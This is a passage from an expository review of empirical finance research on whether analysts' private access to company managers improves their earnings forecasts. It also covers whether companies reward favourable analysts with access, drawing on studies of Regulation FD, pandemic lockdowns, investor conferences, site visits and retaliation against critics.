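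They could not watch analysts at work, so they inferred this from the forecasts, using a model that Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens had published in 1998. It splits errors into a shared and a personal part, as the earlier model did with staff answers. Here the shared part, with variance C, comes from information available to all analysts, and the personal part, with variance D, appears as disagreement between them. If analysts give each piece of information its proper weight, then

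precision of common information = C/(C + D)²

precision of private information = D/(C + D)².

Precision is the inverse of variance, so higher is better. The precisions of common and private information add up to 1/(C + D), the precision of a single analyst's forecast. Suppose that, in squared cents, C is 16 and D is 4 before the rule, and C is 12 and D is 8 after it. A single forecast is as accurate as before, because the total is still 20. But the precision of private information has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, while that of common information has fallen from 0.04 to 0.03. The average of many analysts' forecasts is now more accurate, because less of the error is shared.

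Mohanram and Sunder's early results followed this pattern. Analysts' common information became less precise, their private information became more precise, and total precision stayed about the same. In the later version, the precision of common information held steady and that of private information increased.

In this model, however, confusion can look like research. If C stays at 16 and D rises from 4 to 8 because analysts are guessing, the formula gives an increase in private precision from 0.010 to about 0.014, although nobody has learned anything. Changes in analysts' coverage are more direct evidence. At large brokerages, the average analyst dropped about one company, and analysts shifted from widely followed companies to less followed ones.

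Analysts may have kept their forecasts accurate by replacing private access with their own work, and covered fewer companies as a result. Private access may therefore have been useful even though accuracy stayed stable without it. An assessor who loses access to staff could similarly reach the same accuracy by running more tests, if she had the time and money.

Companies also changed their behaviour. *The effect of Regulation FD on the properties of management earnings forecasts* (2012) found that managers' public forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate after the rule, while foreign companies' forecasts showed no such change. Analysts therefore lost private guidance but received better public guidance. Comparing their errors before and after the rule measures the combined effect of both changes, analysts' extra effort and any effect of the downturn.

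### A similar rule in Europe

The EU's Market Abuse Directive also aimed to stop managers from privately disclosing company information to analysts. Member states implemented it with different penalties and enforcement budgets, so researchers could check whether accuracy changed more where enforcement was stricter. Cowan and Salotti (2020), in *Anti-Selective Disclosure Regulation and Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Usefulness*, found that forecasts became more accurate after a country implemented the directive, and that they improved more under stricter enforcement. This is the opposite of what the studies that found harm in the United States reported.

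This link with enforcement makes coincidence less likely than it would be for a single national rule with one starting date. Cowan and Salotti attribute relatively little of the improvement to companies voluntarily publishing more. That leaves at least two possible reasons. Analysts may have worked harder, as Mohanram and Sunder think they did in the United States, or private guidance may have been slanted enough to do more harm than good. In the second case, analysts would have been like the assessor whose estimate gets worse when she trusts a biased member of staff. Share prices did not react more strongly to analysts' forecasts, however, until later EU legislation improved enforcement of trading rules.

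### The lockdown experiment

The lockdowns of 2020 restricted a different kind of access. Analysts could still telephone managers, hold video calls and read everything companies published, but they could not visit an office or have lunch with a supplier. In *Forecasting Earnings from Home* (*Management Science*, 2026), Durney, Kyung and colleagues studied analysts who had previously benefited from meeting "other informed parties" in person. During the lockdown, these analysts' accuracy fell more than other analysts' did, and their advantage disappeared. It returned when the restrictions ended.

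The advantage's return matters because Regulation FD stayed in force, so any lasting change in the market after 2000 could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. A lasting change cannot explain an advantage that disappears and then returns. Neither can differences in talent, since the analysts with good access were presumably as talented in April 2020 as in January. The lockdown study also has a comparison group, because the lockdown took more from analysts who had relied on meetings than from those who had not, whereas Regulation FD applied to all analysts of US companies from the same day. A general collapse in earnings or a company's decision to stop publishing guidance makes forecasting harder for both groups, but neither would by itself erase the difference between them.

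Liu, Wang and Ward (2023), in *The Effect of In-Person Interaction on Analysts' Forecast Accuracy*, tested whether the same analyst forecast earnings more accurately for local companies than for distant ones, and whether the difference changed when either the analyst's state or the company's state was in lockdown. They used 212,343 quarterly forecasts by 1,871 analysts for 3,624 US companies, made between January 2016 and June 2020. They counted a company as local if its headquarters lay within 100 kilometres of where the analyst worked. They measured accuracy as each forecast's error minus the average error of all analysts forecasting that company's earnings for that quarter.

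Analysts' forecasts were normally more accurate for local companies, but this advantage disappeared during lockdown. Living near a company could help an analyst meet people or understand the local economy. Lockdown stopped the meetings but, Liu and colleagues argue, didn't take away analysts' knowledge of the area, so the meetings were probably the source of the advantage. Larger errors during the pandemic don't easily explain the result, because if everyone's errors had doubled, the gap between local and distant forecasts would have doubled too.

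The advantage may not have fully returned after the lockdowns. Liu and colleagues extended their data to the end of 2021 and found weak evidence that it was smaller than before. Some people may have kept avoiding meetings, but the difference persisted when the researchers counted only the period after vaccines became available.

The lockdown also changed how analysts worked. In *All in a Day's Work*, Ben-Rephael, Carlin and colleagues (2026) followed 336 analysts through the online status of their Bloomberg terminals, which many finance professionals use for market data. They treated days without activity as a rough sign of travel. Among analysts who had been away more than the median in late 2019, relative errors rose by 11.7 per cent in the first half of 2020, mainly for companies at least 300 miles away. But analysts with long commutes gained time. Each hour of daily commuting before the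 pandemic predicted a working day about 1.3 hours longer in lockdown, and the longer days improved accuracy. If well-connected analysts also differed from the rest in their commutes or their duties at home, a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of lost meetings with that of changed effort.

Liu and colleagues' comparison may understate the loss. They used analysts' distant companies as the group that the lockdown affected less, but analysts who travelled frequently lost meetings with those companies too.

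Because these comparisons are relative, they can't show how much accuracy the profession lost as a whole. *Team versus individual* (Shen, 2022) found that analysts who work in teams and analysts who work alone both did worse while working from home than in normal times. That decline includes the effect of the pandemic itself, so the comparison has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of Regulation FD.

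The studies also differ on which analysts needed the meetings most. *Forecasting Earnings from Home* found a stronger effect among analysts who had followed a company for a shorter time, which suggests that accumulated knowledge can substitute for personal contact. Liu and colleagues found a significant loss only among more experienced analysts, and suggested that this group gathers more of its information outside the office. The two studies define access differently, which may explain the disagreement, but there is not yet a good basis for saying whether less or more experienced analysts gain more from meeting people.

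The lockdown results also don't isolate the effect of losing conversations with managers, because analysts could no longer meet suppliers and ordinary employees either. Liu and colleagues looked separately at analysts who had attended the same university as one of the company's directors, on the theory that this tie keeps a private channel open. They found a significant loss of the local advantage only among analysts without the tie. A result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two hardly differ, so this is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, that analysts who already knew a director could still phone them.

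## Do analysts who still meet managers privately forecast better?

Regulation FD and the lockdowns took access away from analysts. Other studies compare analysts who had more of the private contact that stayed legal with those who had less. This contact seems to improve forecasts slightly, by about 5 per cent of an average forecast error after investor conferences in the United States and about 10 per cent after company visits in China.

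In a survey of 365 sell-side analysts by Brown, Call and colleagues, respondents described private phone calls with managers as extremely valuable and said the calls helped them forecast earnings. Soltes (2013), in *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, points out that their comments do not show whether the forecasts improved. Analysts also have a commercial reason to stay close to managers, because large investors give trading business to brokers who arrange meetings with management. All four research directors whom Soltes interviewed mentioned this motive. Analysts may therefore value a meeting even when they learn nothing about earnings from it.

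### Why a simple comparison misleads

Skilled analysts may get more meetings because of their skill. Suppose half of all analysts are skilled and their forecasts are off by an average of 8 cents a share, while the other half are off by 12 cents. Suppose also that meeting managers changes neither figure. If 60 per cent of the skilled analysts and 20 per cent of the others get meetings, the average error will be 9 cents for analysts with meetings and 10.7 cents for those without. Meetings would appear to cut errors by 16 per cent even though they had no effect.

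Two other factors make it hard to tell whether private meetings improve forecasts. Large brokers can afford better data and more assistants, and their analysts also get meetings more easily. Companies choose whom to meet, and may prefer analysts who think well of them.

Soltes had unusually direct evidence on which analysts get private access to managers. A company worth more than $10 billion, listed on the New York Stock Exchange, logged its executives' private contacts with analysts from November 2010 to October 2011. Allowing for other differences, an analyst whose employer had helped the company raise money had a 41 per cent chance of a private contact in a given month, against 13 per cent for other analysts. Well-known brokers and award-winning analysts also got more contact. Veterans, however, got less, with a 12 per cent chance against 34 per cent for a relatively new analyst. If analysts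 call managers most when they know least, a simple comparison of forecasts could also make access look less useful than it is.

### Forecasts after investor conferences

Brokers regularly invite companies to present at conferences for investors. The managers give a talk and take questions, often with the broker's own analyst as moderator. The analyst may then lead the managers' private meetings with the broker's clients. Analysts from rival firms rarely attend. They can sometimes watch the talk by webcast, but they miss the private meetings, dinners and golf outings.

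*Access to management and the informativeness of analyst research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) compares analysts with more and less access, using data on 2,749 conferences that 107 brokers held between 2004 and 2010. It counts a broker as a company's host if the company appeared at one of the broker's conferences at any time in those years. Hosts issued about 18,000 of the nearly 50,000 recommendation changes in the sample.

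The researchers first measured how far a share's price moved when an analyst upgraded or downgraded it. They took the share's return over that day and the next and subtracted the return on a portfolio of similar shares. A larger move suggests that investors thought the analyst had useful information. The researchers left out upgrades and downgrades made around earnings announcements and company guidance, because the company's own news could have moved the price.

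Upgrades by hosts raised the share price by 3.15 per cent on average, against 2.06 per cent for other analysts. In the three months after a conference, the figures were 3.59 and 1.74 per cent. Downgrades followed a similar pattern. But hosts worked for larger firms, which employed 90 analysts on average, against 47 for other analysts' firms. Hosts were also more likely to be all-stars and tended to follow smaller companies. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the hosts' average advantage on upgrades fell from 1.09 to 0.35 percentage points, so the differences accounted for about two thirds of it. The advantage after a conference fell proportionally less, from 1.85 to 0.81 points.

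A stricter test used analysts who had covered the same company both at a broker that hosted it and at one that did not. Their recommendation changes moved the price by 0.66 points more when they worked for the host, and by a further 0.34 points in the three months after a conference. Differences in talent cannot explain this, since the test compares each analyst with herself. The host might still have had better data or a larger sales force, though the researchers adjusted for the number of analysts at each broker. The 0.66-point estimate is also based on only about 870 recommendation changes.

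If managers pass on something useful at a conference, the host's advantage should be greatest soon afterwards. In the first three trading days that the researchers examined, hosts' upgrades moved prices by 1.51 points more than other analysts' did. But there were only 88 such upgrades, and the difference from the rest of the month was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled upgrades with downgrades. The hosts' adjusted advantage on upgrades was 0.50 points in the quarter before a conference, 0.68 in the quarter after it, 0.34 in the next and 0.81 in the one after that. These figures fit regular contact between the host and the company better than information from a single event, which would not normally become more valuable six months later. Brokers that had hosted a company four or more times also had a clear advantage on upgrades, of 0.72 points, while those that had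 hosted it once had almost none.

Price moves measure what investors believe, and investors may overrate analysts who appear on stage with the chief executive. If so, prices should have drifted back later, but Green and colleagues found no significant reversal over the next three months. They also checked accuracy directly, using 353,871 forecasts of annual earnings and expressing each analyst's relative error as a percentage of the average error for that company and year.

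Hosts were not significantly more accurate than other analysts in general. In the three months after a conference, however, their errors were about 5 per cent smaller, or about 19 cents a share where other analysts missed by 20. The figure stayed between 4 and 5 per cent when the researchers adjusted for how hard each company was to forecast that year and for each analyst's usual accuracy. Analysts at other brokers did not improve after conferences, so the public presentation is unlikely to explain the hosts' gain.

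This result is hard to explain by talent or resources alone, because hosts had both all year but were more accurate only after conferences. It also casts some doubt on the price results. Hosts moved prices more than other analysts even when their forecasts were no better, so part of their effect on prices may reflect influence. Alternatively, hosts may have known things that affect a company's value but not this year's earnings.

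Other analysts also tended to follow the hosts. For each forecast, the researchers added up the days separating it from each of the two forecasts before it, then divided by the same sum for the two after it. If the earlier forecasts came four and six days before, and the later ones two and three days after, the ratio is 10/5, or 2. A high ratio means rivals respond quickly to an analyst who was not reacting to anyone herself. Hosts had higher ratios, especially after conferences.

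The conference itself may not explain all of the 5 per cent gain in accuracy. An analyst who is about to question a chief executive in front of her best clients will prepare, and the preparation alone could improve her forecast. She might also learn something from the clients, which Green and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. However, analysts who host no conferences can still phone managers, and fewer than 5 per cent of the contacts in Soltes's log took place at investor conferences. The gain therefore reflects some extra access, and the gain from having access rather than none could be larger.

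### What companies' own records show

Soltes could observe the telephone calls, which made up 85 per cent of the 75 contacts in the log. He compared each analyst's forecast on the day of a contact with her next forecast for the same period. Across 173 such pairs, the average error fell from 3.8 to 3.6 per cent of actual earnings, a drop that could easily have happened by chance.

The sample is too small to show that private contact does not help, though later papers often cite this result as evidence that it doesn't. The fall in error from 3.8 to 3.6 is an improvement of about 5 per cent, the same as after conferences. Judging by the reported level of significance, the data are compatible with errors between 4 per cent larger and 15 per cent smaller.

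In the 51 cases where the analyst updated her forecast within a week, the average error fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent, which is borderline significant. The median stayed at 3.1 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from a few large errors shrinking. Even this gain may not be due to the conversation, because forecasts usually get better as the results approach, and Soltes had no comparison group of analysts who updated at the same time without calling.

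He also noted that analysts waited 26 days on average before updating, which would be odd if they had just learned something important about earnings. Analysts may have learned so little from the calls partly because the company's rules barred private contact in the two weeks before it announced results, when managers know most about those results.

Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, obtained a longer record from a different company, covering 935 private meetings with 340 institutional investors between November 2004 and March 2010. The chief executive attended 831 of the meetings. Investors don't publish forecasts, so the researchers looked at whether the investors bought before the share price rose and sold before it fell.

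In quarters when investors who had met managers increased their holdings by one standard deviation more than average, the company's shares returned 4.2 percentage points more over the following month, after adjustment for the returns of similar companies. This effect is very large, but the estimate is rough. It is based on one company and 57 monthly returns, and its 95 per cent range is about 1 to 7 points. Trades by investors who had not met managers did not predict returns, but that estimate was so imprecise that the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

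Comparing the same investors at different times is more useful, because it rules out permanent differences in skill as an explanation. Their trades predicted returns in quarters when they had a meeting and not in other quarters, although this difference too falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The company's choice of whom to meet is also less of a problem than usual, because its policy was to accept every request from an institutional investor, though it decided how soon. But investors might have asked for a meeting when they already suspected something. Solomon and Soltes therefore looked separately at meetings held at conferences and got similar results. Neither side could easily choose the dates of those meetings, although investors could still decide whether to attend.

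Only hedge funds seem to have benefited. Investment advisers, pension funds and banks met the same managers, but their trades showed no significant improvement. If managers had revealed something as plain as next quarter's earnings, these other investors could have used it too. Solomon and Soltes think it more likely that hedge funds asked better questions, or had done enough research to see what a harmless-sounding answer implied.

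### Visits to the company

In China, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange has required its listed companies to report who visits them since 2009, so researchers can study visits to many companies instead of relying on one cooperative company. On a typical visit, analysts talk to staff for an hour or two and then tour the factory or building site. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2016) collected records of 6,651 visits to 931 companies between 2009 and 2012 for *Seeing is Believing*.

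One study compared analysts who visited a company with others who followed the same company, using forecasts from the six months before each visit and the month after it. Before the visit, both groups had an average error of about 1.24 per cent of the share price. Afterwards, it was 1.08 per cent for visitors and 1.20 per cent for the others. Visitors' average error therefore fell by 0.12 percentage points more, or about a tenth of the original error. *Do Analysts Gain an Informational Advantage by Visiting Listed Companies?* (Han, Kong and Liu, 2018) also found that visits made forecasts significantly more accurate.

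This design cancels out the effect of news that makes a company easier to forecast, because such news helps both groups. Lasting differences in talent or resources should have shown up before the visit, but the two groups forecast equally well then. Companies' preferences also matter less, because the exchange tells companies to accommodate visitors as far as possible. In the researchers' interviews, analysts and managers said that companies seldom refuse visits outside sensitive periods, although an analyst's status affects which date she gets. The results also held when Cheng and colleagues compared visitors only with analysts who had visited the same company at some other time.

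Visitors may be more likely to revise their forecasts in the following month, and a fresh forecast is usually better than an old one. The researchers counted an unchanged forecast as no improvement, which could have exaggerated the benefit of a visit, but their conclusions stayed the same when they dropped analysts who had not updated. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that preparation remains a possible explanation, as it does for conferences.

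Visits helped most when the analyst worked far away and when few others had visited recently. This is compatible with the hedge fund finding that the most sophisticated investors gained most, because an investor can be very good at interpreting answers and still know little about a particular company. Together, the two results suggest that a skilled newcomer has the most to gain from access.

A visit also takes time away from other work. According to *You can't have it both ways* (2025), site visits make analysts less accurate about the companies they do not visit, especially when the visited company is complex or the analyst is busy. Analysts also become more optimistic about these unvisited companies. Another of Cheng and colleagues' tests compared an analyst's forecasts for companies she had visited with her forecasts for those she had not. If visits make her forecasts for the unvisited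 companies worse, the difference will overstate what she learned.

### School ties and AI tools

Du, Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Friends and Machines* that private conversations with managers became more valuable to analysts, even though generative AI made it much quicker to digest a company's public statements. They treated analysts who shared a school tie with a company's executives as having better access, and looked at forecasts for the next quarter made just after an earnings announcement. Once analysts had adopted AI, following the release of ChatGPT, those with ties became more accurate relative to those without.

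This effect disappeared during unexpected ChatGPT outages and was stronger among analysts more inclined to use AI. Du and colleagues suggest that AI tools save connected analysts time when many companies report at once and help them make better use of what executives tell them.

The outages are good evidence that AI was involved, because analysts could not choose when ChatGPT failed. They are weaker evidence about access to executives, because school ties stayed in place during the outages, so they don't isolate the effect of those ties. Connected analysts may, for instance, have gone to better universities and learn new software faster. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need an event that cut off analysts' access to executives while ChatGPT kept working.

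### Which explanations the designs rule out

| Comparison | What it largely rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and other analysts, with adjustments (Green and colleagues) | Measured differences, such as broker size and experience | Unmeasured talent; companies' choice of host |
| The same analyst and company at different brokers (Green and colleagues) | The analyst's lasting talent and personal ties | Other resources of the new employer |
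| Hosts after a conference and at other times (Green and colleagues) | Lasting talent and resources | Preparation; conversations with clients |
| The same analyst before and after a contact (Soltes) | Lasting talent and resources | Forecasts improving as results approach |
| The same investors with and without a meeting (Solomon and Soltes) | Lasting skill; most of the company's choice | Investors asking to meet when they already know something |
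| Visitors and non-visitors, before and after (Cheng and colleagues) | Lasting talent and resources; shared news; most of the company's choice | Preparation for the visit |
| Connected and unconnected analysts, before and after AI (Du and colleagues) | Any advantage that connected analysts had all along | Connected analysts being better at using AI |

The most obvious objection to this research is that analysts who meet managers may be more talented. It is also the objection that the research answers best, because several comparisons hold the analyst constant and still show a benefit. These comparisons can't rule out that the analyst worked harder on a company around the time she met its managers. The lockdown studies are stronger on this point because analysts did not choose when their meetings stopped. They also found that meetings helped, so extra work is unlikely to explain the whole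 benefit.

The distinction matters little for some purposes. If an analyst prepares thoroughly only because she has a meeting, granting the meeting improves her forecast whatever the manager says. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether managers' answers contain information, or whether good written questions would have worked as well.

### Senior managers and other employees

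Most of this evidence concerns people at the top of a company. Conference hosts meet senior executives, school ties connect analysts with executives, and the chief executive attended almost nine in ten of the meetings that Solomon and Soltes studied.

Soltes's log includes conversations with slightly less senior managers. On the company's public calls, analysts could question four people, including the chief executive and the finance chief. In private they also spoke to eleven others, mostly the heads of regions and product divisions. One research director called divisional managers the best source, because they know the details of the business and are "less polished when speaking with us". Nobody has tested that opinion. Analysts avoid mentioning these conversations in their reports to keep the managers out of trouble, so it is difficult to trace what they learned. Even the division heads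 are executive vice presidents, far senior to the staff who run machines or answer customers' complaints.

The Chinese visits provide the closest evidence on access to ordinary staff. Top executives took part in only 15 per cent of visits, according to records from 2013, the year after the main sample ends. Visitors usually met investor relations managers and middle managers, and their forecasts still improved, so analysts can evidently learn something useful without seeing the chief executive. It is unknown whether they learn more from middle managers than from top executives, because the studies of executives covered different countries and used different measures.

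Much of the benefit may also come from seeing the site rather than talking to people there. The improvement was larger for manufacturers, for companies with more physical assets and for those with fewer lines of business, where a tour shows more of what determines earnings. However, Cheng and colleagues did not separate the effect of the tour from that of the conversations. The investor relations managers who approved the visit usually organised the tour and came along, so visitors were not free to wander and question whomever they liked.

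## Do companies reward favourable analysts with access?

Analysts who meet managers forecast slightly better, but the company usually decides whom its managers meet. Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) surveyed 610 investor relations officers at US companies and describe them as gatekeepers who often control access to senior managers and are also supposed to present the company favourably. If these officers prefer analysts who write favourably about the company, access could make analysts better informed but less frank. It could have the same effect on AI evaluators, who depend on developers' goodwill.

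### Optimism as the price of information

*Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) models analysts who want the smallest possible squared error and can improve their access to managers by being optimistic. In this model, analysts do best by deliberately forecasting too high.

The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose an analyst adds b cents to her honest estimate of earnings per share. Her expected squared error is then

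b² + V(b),

where V(b) is the variance of her honest estimate. It falls as b rises, because pleased managers tell her more. Say that V is 25 without any flattery, and that each added cent lowers it by 6, up to a limit of 4 cents.

| Added optimism (cents) | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
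| 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 |

The analyst's forecast is most accurate when she adds 3 cents, which reduces her typical error from 5 cents to 4. A bias of a tenth of a cent adds only 0.01 to the squared error, while the information she gets in return removes 0.6. Some flattery therefore improves accuracy whenever managers reward even small amounts of it. If each cent of optimism lowers the variance by k, the best amount is k/2 cents, so analysts should flatter most where managers' information is hardest to replace.

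An investor who knows about the 3 cents of optimism can subtract them, which reduces the typical error to about 2.6 cents, roughly half that of an honest analyst without access. Investors who don't know may be worse off, especially if they average several forecasts. Suppose ten analysts make errors that are independent apart from the shared optimism. The typical error of their average is 1.6 cents if all ten are honest and have no access, but 3.1 cents if all ten flatter, even though each flattering analyst is more accurate than an honest one.

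Lim found that the bias in individual analysts' forecasts varied with the characteristics of analysts and companies, as the model predicts. But analysts can be optimistic for other reasons. Hong and Kubik point out that brokers earn commissions when clients trade, and that optimistic forecasts attract new buyers, while few clients are willing to bet on a falling price. To show that access is involved, researchers need evidence that analysts' access changes depending on what they publish.

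### Retaliation, softening and selection

Access and favourable opinions can be correlated for three reasons. Companies may cut off analysts who criticise them (retaliation). Analysts who have access may tone down what they publish, out of gratitude or to avoid losing it (softening). Or companies may give access to analysts who already liked them (selection).

If companies only select analysts who are already favourable, access changes nobody's mind, but the best-informed analysts are also the friendliest. If access softens analysts, they write less harshly than they would have without meeting the managers. If companies retaliate by withdrawing access, critics become less well informed and their later work suffers, even if their criticism was right. Fear of retaliation can also cause softening, which makes the two hard to study separately.

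### After an upgrade or a downgrade

In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006), Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto used analysts' forecasts to test whether managers retaliate against unfavourable recommendations. They could not observe managers' contact with analysts, so they assumed that an analyst who got more information from managers would become more accurate relative to others covering the same company. They analysed roughly 20,000 recommendations issued between September 1993 and June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts' relative accuracy improved significantly more after an upgrade than after a downgrade.

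This before-and-after comparison largely rules out lasting differences in skill or friendliness. It also rules out softening, since the opinion came first. But it does not show whether managers rewarded the upgraders or punished the downgraders, because either would produce the same gap. An analyst who has just told her clients to sell may also spend less time on the company.

The gap was no longer statistically detectable after Regulation FD restricted private disclosure. That counts against the last explanation, because analysts could still lose interest in a company under the rule. But the data cover only about 20 months under the rule, so the researchers could have missed a smaller gap.

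Companies also choose which analysts ask questions on their earnings calls, where managers present the latest results. Everyone on the call hears the answer, but it can be more useful to the analyst who asked, because it may fill a gap in research that only she has done. In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, Mayew (2008) studied transcripts of calls held after Regulation FD took effect. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and those who downgraded a company took part less afterwards.

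Mayew's evidence is more direct than Chen and Matsumoto's, because a transcript records access itself. But it omits people who waited in the queue and never spoke, so the company may have passed over some of the missing critics, while others may not have tried to ask anything.

Being unable to ask questions on earnings calls probably makes an analyst's forecasts only a little less accurate. *Using earnings conference calls to identify analysts with superior private information* found that analysts who asked questions on calls from 2002 to 2005 issued slightly more accurate and slightly more timely forecasts immediately afterwards. Part of the difference may reflect what they knew before the call.

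### Forecasts that start high and end low

Early in the year, managers prefer high forecasts because optimism supports the share price. Just before the results, they would rather have a forecast that the company can beat. The timing matters most to executives who want to sell their own shares, because companies usually allow them to do so only after an earnings announcement.

Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, examined whether analysts benefit when their first forecast is above a company's actual earnings and their last is at or below them. The main sample runs from 1983 to June 2000 and covers 7,871 analysts, with 228,904 combinations of analyst, company and year. Forecasts followed this pattern in 26 per cent of cases and switched from too low to too high in only 9 per cent.

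The researchers ranked the analysts covering each company by the accuracy of their last forecast, from 100 for the best to 0 for the worst. Analysts whose forecasts started high and ended low scored about 6.5 points more than the others. For a company with 21 analysts, the average in the sample, this is a little more than one place in the ranking. Analysts who were too optimistic throughout did worse than those who switched from high to low, and analysts who were too pessimistic throughout did no better. Steady optimism of the kind in Lim's model therefore does not seem to have helped analysts forecast more accurately.

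The pattern was also associated with greater job security. Ke and Yu count analysts as fired if they disappear from the database or move from a large broker to a small one, which happened to 15 per cent of analysts in an average year. Some of those who left may have found better work. Analysts who used the pattern one standard deviation more than average were about 1 percentage point less likely to be fired by this measure, even when their current accuracy was the same.

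Analysts whose forecasts move from above the result to below it could score as more accurate without any help from managers, because the same final forecast determines both the pattern and the accuracy score. These analysts have also revised their forecasts, and attentive analysts may both revise more and forecast better. Two findings make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Analysts whose forecasts moved from below the result to above it were less accurate. Analysts who followed the high-to-low pattern in one year also made more accurate annual forecasts the next, even after adjusting for their accuracy in the first year, although the equivalent result for quarterly forecasts was not statistically significant.

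The possibility that access came first is harder to rule out. If a manager privately steers an analyst towards a figure slightly below the true one, the analyst's forecast will be both accurate and easy for the company to beat, whether or not the analyst meant to please anyone. Ke and Yu found a larger advantage at companies where executives sold many shares and earnings were hard to predict, as their theory implies. But it rose only from about 6.1 points to 7.6, so most of the advantage existed even where managers had no unusual reason to want the pattern. Ke and Yu stress that their findings are associations, which may have other explanations.

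### Favours from executives

In *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, Westphal and Clement (2008) examined whether executives' personal and professional favours influence analysts' ratings. Of the analysts they surveyed in the early 2000s, 63 per cent said they had received favours from top executives, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings* (2007). The most common favour, at 28 per cent of the total, was an introduction to a top manager at another company, followed by career advice at 20 per cent. Others included meeting an analyst's clients, recommending the analyst for a job and helping the analyst get into a private club.

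Analysts who had received at least two favours were half as likely as those who had received none to downgrade a company after it reported poor results. Favours also made a downgrade 65 per cent less likely after a company bought a business outside its main line, a move investors generally dislike.

This is the best evidence for softening. Only a tenth of the favours were information about the industry, so reassuring information probably doesn't explain why the analysts held back. The researchers also adjusted for how much analysts and executives socialised. Selection is a weaker explanation than usual, because executives gave more favours the further their company's earnings fell short of forecasts. If they were just being kind to old friends, the favours should not have depended on the results. But executives in trouble may have turned first to the analysts most likely to help.

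Westphal and Clement also found that executives refused to take calls or answer questions from analysts who had recently downgraded their company. This retaliation seems to have deterred other analysts from issuing negative ratings, so a company might need to punish only one critic to influence several. Where deterrence works well, researchers will see little retaliation, because few analysts risk it.

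The study comes closest to separating the three effects because it covers both what executives did before a rating and how they treated the analyst afterwards. But it relies heavily on what analysts said about themselves. Some practitioners were also sceptical. Jonathan Stokes of the CFA Centre for Financial Market Integrity, part of a professional body, told the International Business Times that meeting a company's suppliers can be an ordinary part of an analyst's work.

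An experiment could isolate softening better, because researchers can randomly assign which participants have a relationship to protect. Libby, Hunton and colleagues (2008) reported such an experiment with 81 experienced analysts in *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts*. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), the journal retracted the paper after Bentley University reported on an investigation of co-author James Hunton, so the experiment should no longer count as evidence.

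### When companies choose a friendly audience

A company's choice of analysts may depend on what it has to hide. In April 2007, only a few of the 11 analysts who covered the packaging company Sealed Air took part in its earnings call. These analysts already had favourable recommendations on the company, according to *Playing Favorites*, an early version of a paper about such calls. They joked with the chief executive and complimented the company on its quarter, but did not press him about the next one.

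The published version, *Casting Conference Calls*, tested whether this was typical. Companies that disproportionately called on bullish analysts later had more disappointing earnings and more often had to correct their accounts. Trading on the difference between these companies and others would have earned abnormal returns of up to 1.49 per cent a month, or almost 18 per cent a year. The researchers found similar evidence in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

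The analysts on these calls need not have changed their opinions, because the company could keep bad news out of the conversation by choosing people who were unlikely to ask about it. Investors could have taken the list of questioners as a warning, much as Grossman's buyers assume the worst about an unlabelled box of apples. They seem not to have done so, because share prices would then have fallen sooner than they did.

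### Better forecasts and rosier advice

An analyst with good access can be more accurate in her earnings forecasts and less candid in her advice to buy or sell. The company's results soon expose a poor forecast, but the advice is harder to score, so she can favour the company there with less risk to her reputation.

Cen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Analysts and Their Employers Value Access to Management?*, measured access by how often an analyst was among the first to ask questions on earnings calls. In a 2015 draft, *It's Showtime! Conference Call Participation and Analysts' Career Outcomes*, they defined these early questioners as the first two on a call. Early questioners made more accurate and less optimistic earnings forecasts for the next quarter, but more favourable recommendations, than other analysts covering the same company.

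Genuine optimism should raise both the forecast and the recommendation. Managers would prefer a low forecast with a favourable recommendation, since this gives them a target they can beat and encourages people to buy the shares. The mismatch was also greater at companies with fewer institutional investors, where more readers were private investors, who might simply trust the recommendation. But this does not show that speaking early changed anyone's advice, because companies may have called first on analysts who already recommended their shares, as Mayew's results suggest.

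After very disappointing results, early questioners again made more accurate forecasts than later ones, and their forecasts were much less optimistic. Their recommendations were no more favourable, so at least in this situation, access came with no detectable bias in the companies' favour.

The draft also links this kind of access to finding a new job. Between 2003 and 2012, 71 brokers closed, and 500 of their analysts had to look for work. Within a year, 446 of them found a job. Among analysts from the same broker, those who had been early questioners at least once in the year before the closure were 4.5 percentage points more likely to find a job than those who had only asked questions later in a call. For jobs in finance, the difference was about 12 percentage points. Because everyone at the broker lost their job, poor individual performance did not decide who was looking for work.

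Employers may have been paying for connections, skill or both. Analysts who moved to another broker tended to remain early questioners at the same companies, so the access was partly their own. Those who joined investment firms, the "buy side", did not keep their early place. Cen and colleagues concluded in 2020 that both kinds of employer value access, and that access reflects skill as well as connections.

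### Pay and rules

Analysts also have reasons to be critical. *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2013) surveyed analysts, who highly valued private calls with managers. When asked what happens after a forecast or recommendation well below those of their peers, they said the most likely consequence was more credibility with clients, while lower pay or a missed promotion was unlikely. These answers don't contradict the studies of retaliation, because an analyst can gain credibility and still lose access. The survey reached only people who had recently published research, so if less accommodating analysts are more likely to lose their jobs, as Ke and Yu's results suggest, it missed some of those with the worst experiences.

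The respondents said that industry knowledge affected their pay most, followed by the votes in which clients rate brokers' research. They said accurate forecasts had relatively little direct effect. This weakens the motive in Lim's model, in which analysts flatter managers to reduce their own forecast errors. Client votes can encourage either candour or flattery, because large investors want honest advice as well as meetings with management.

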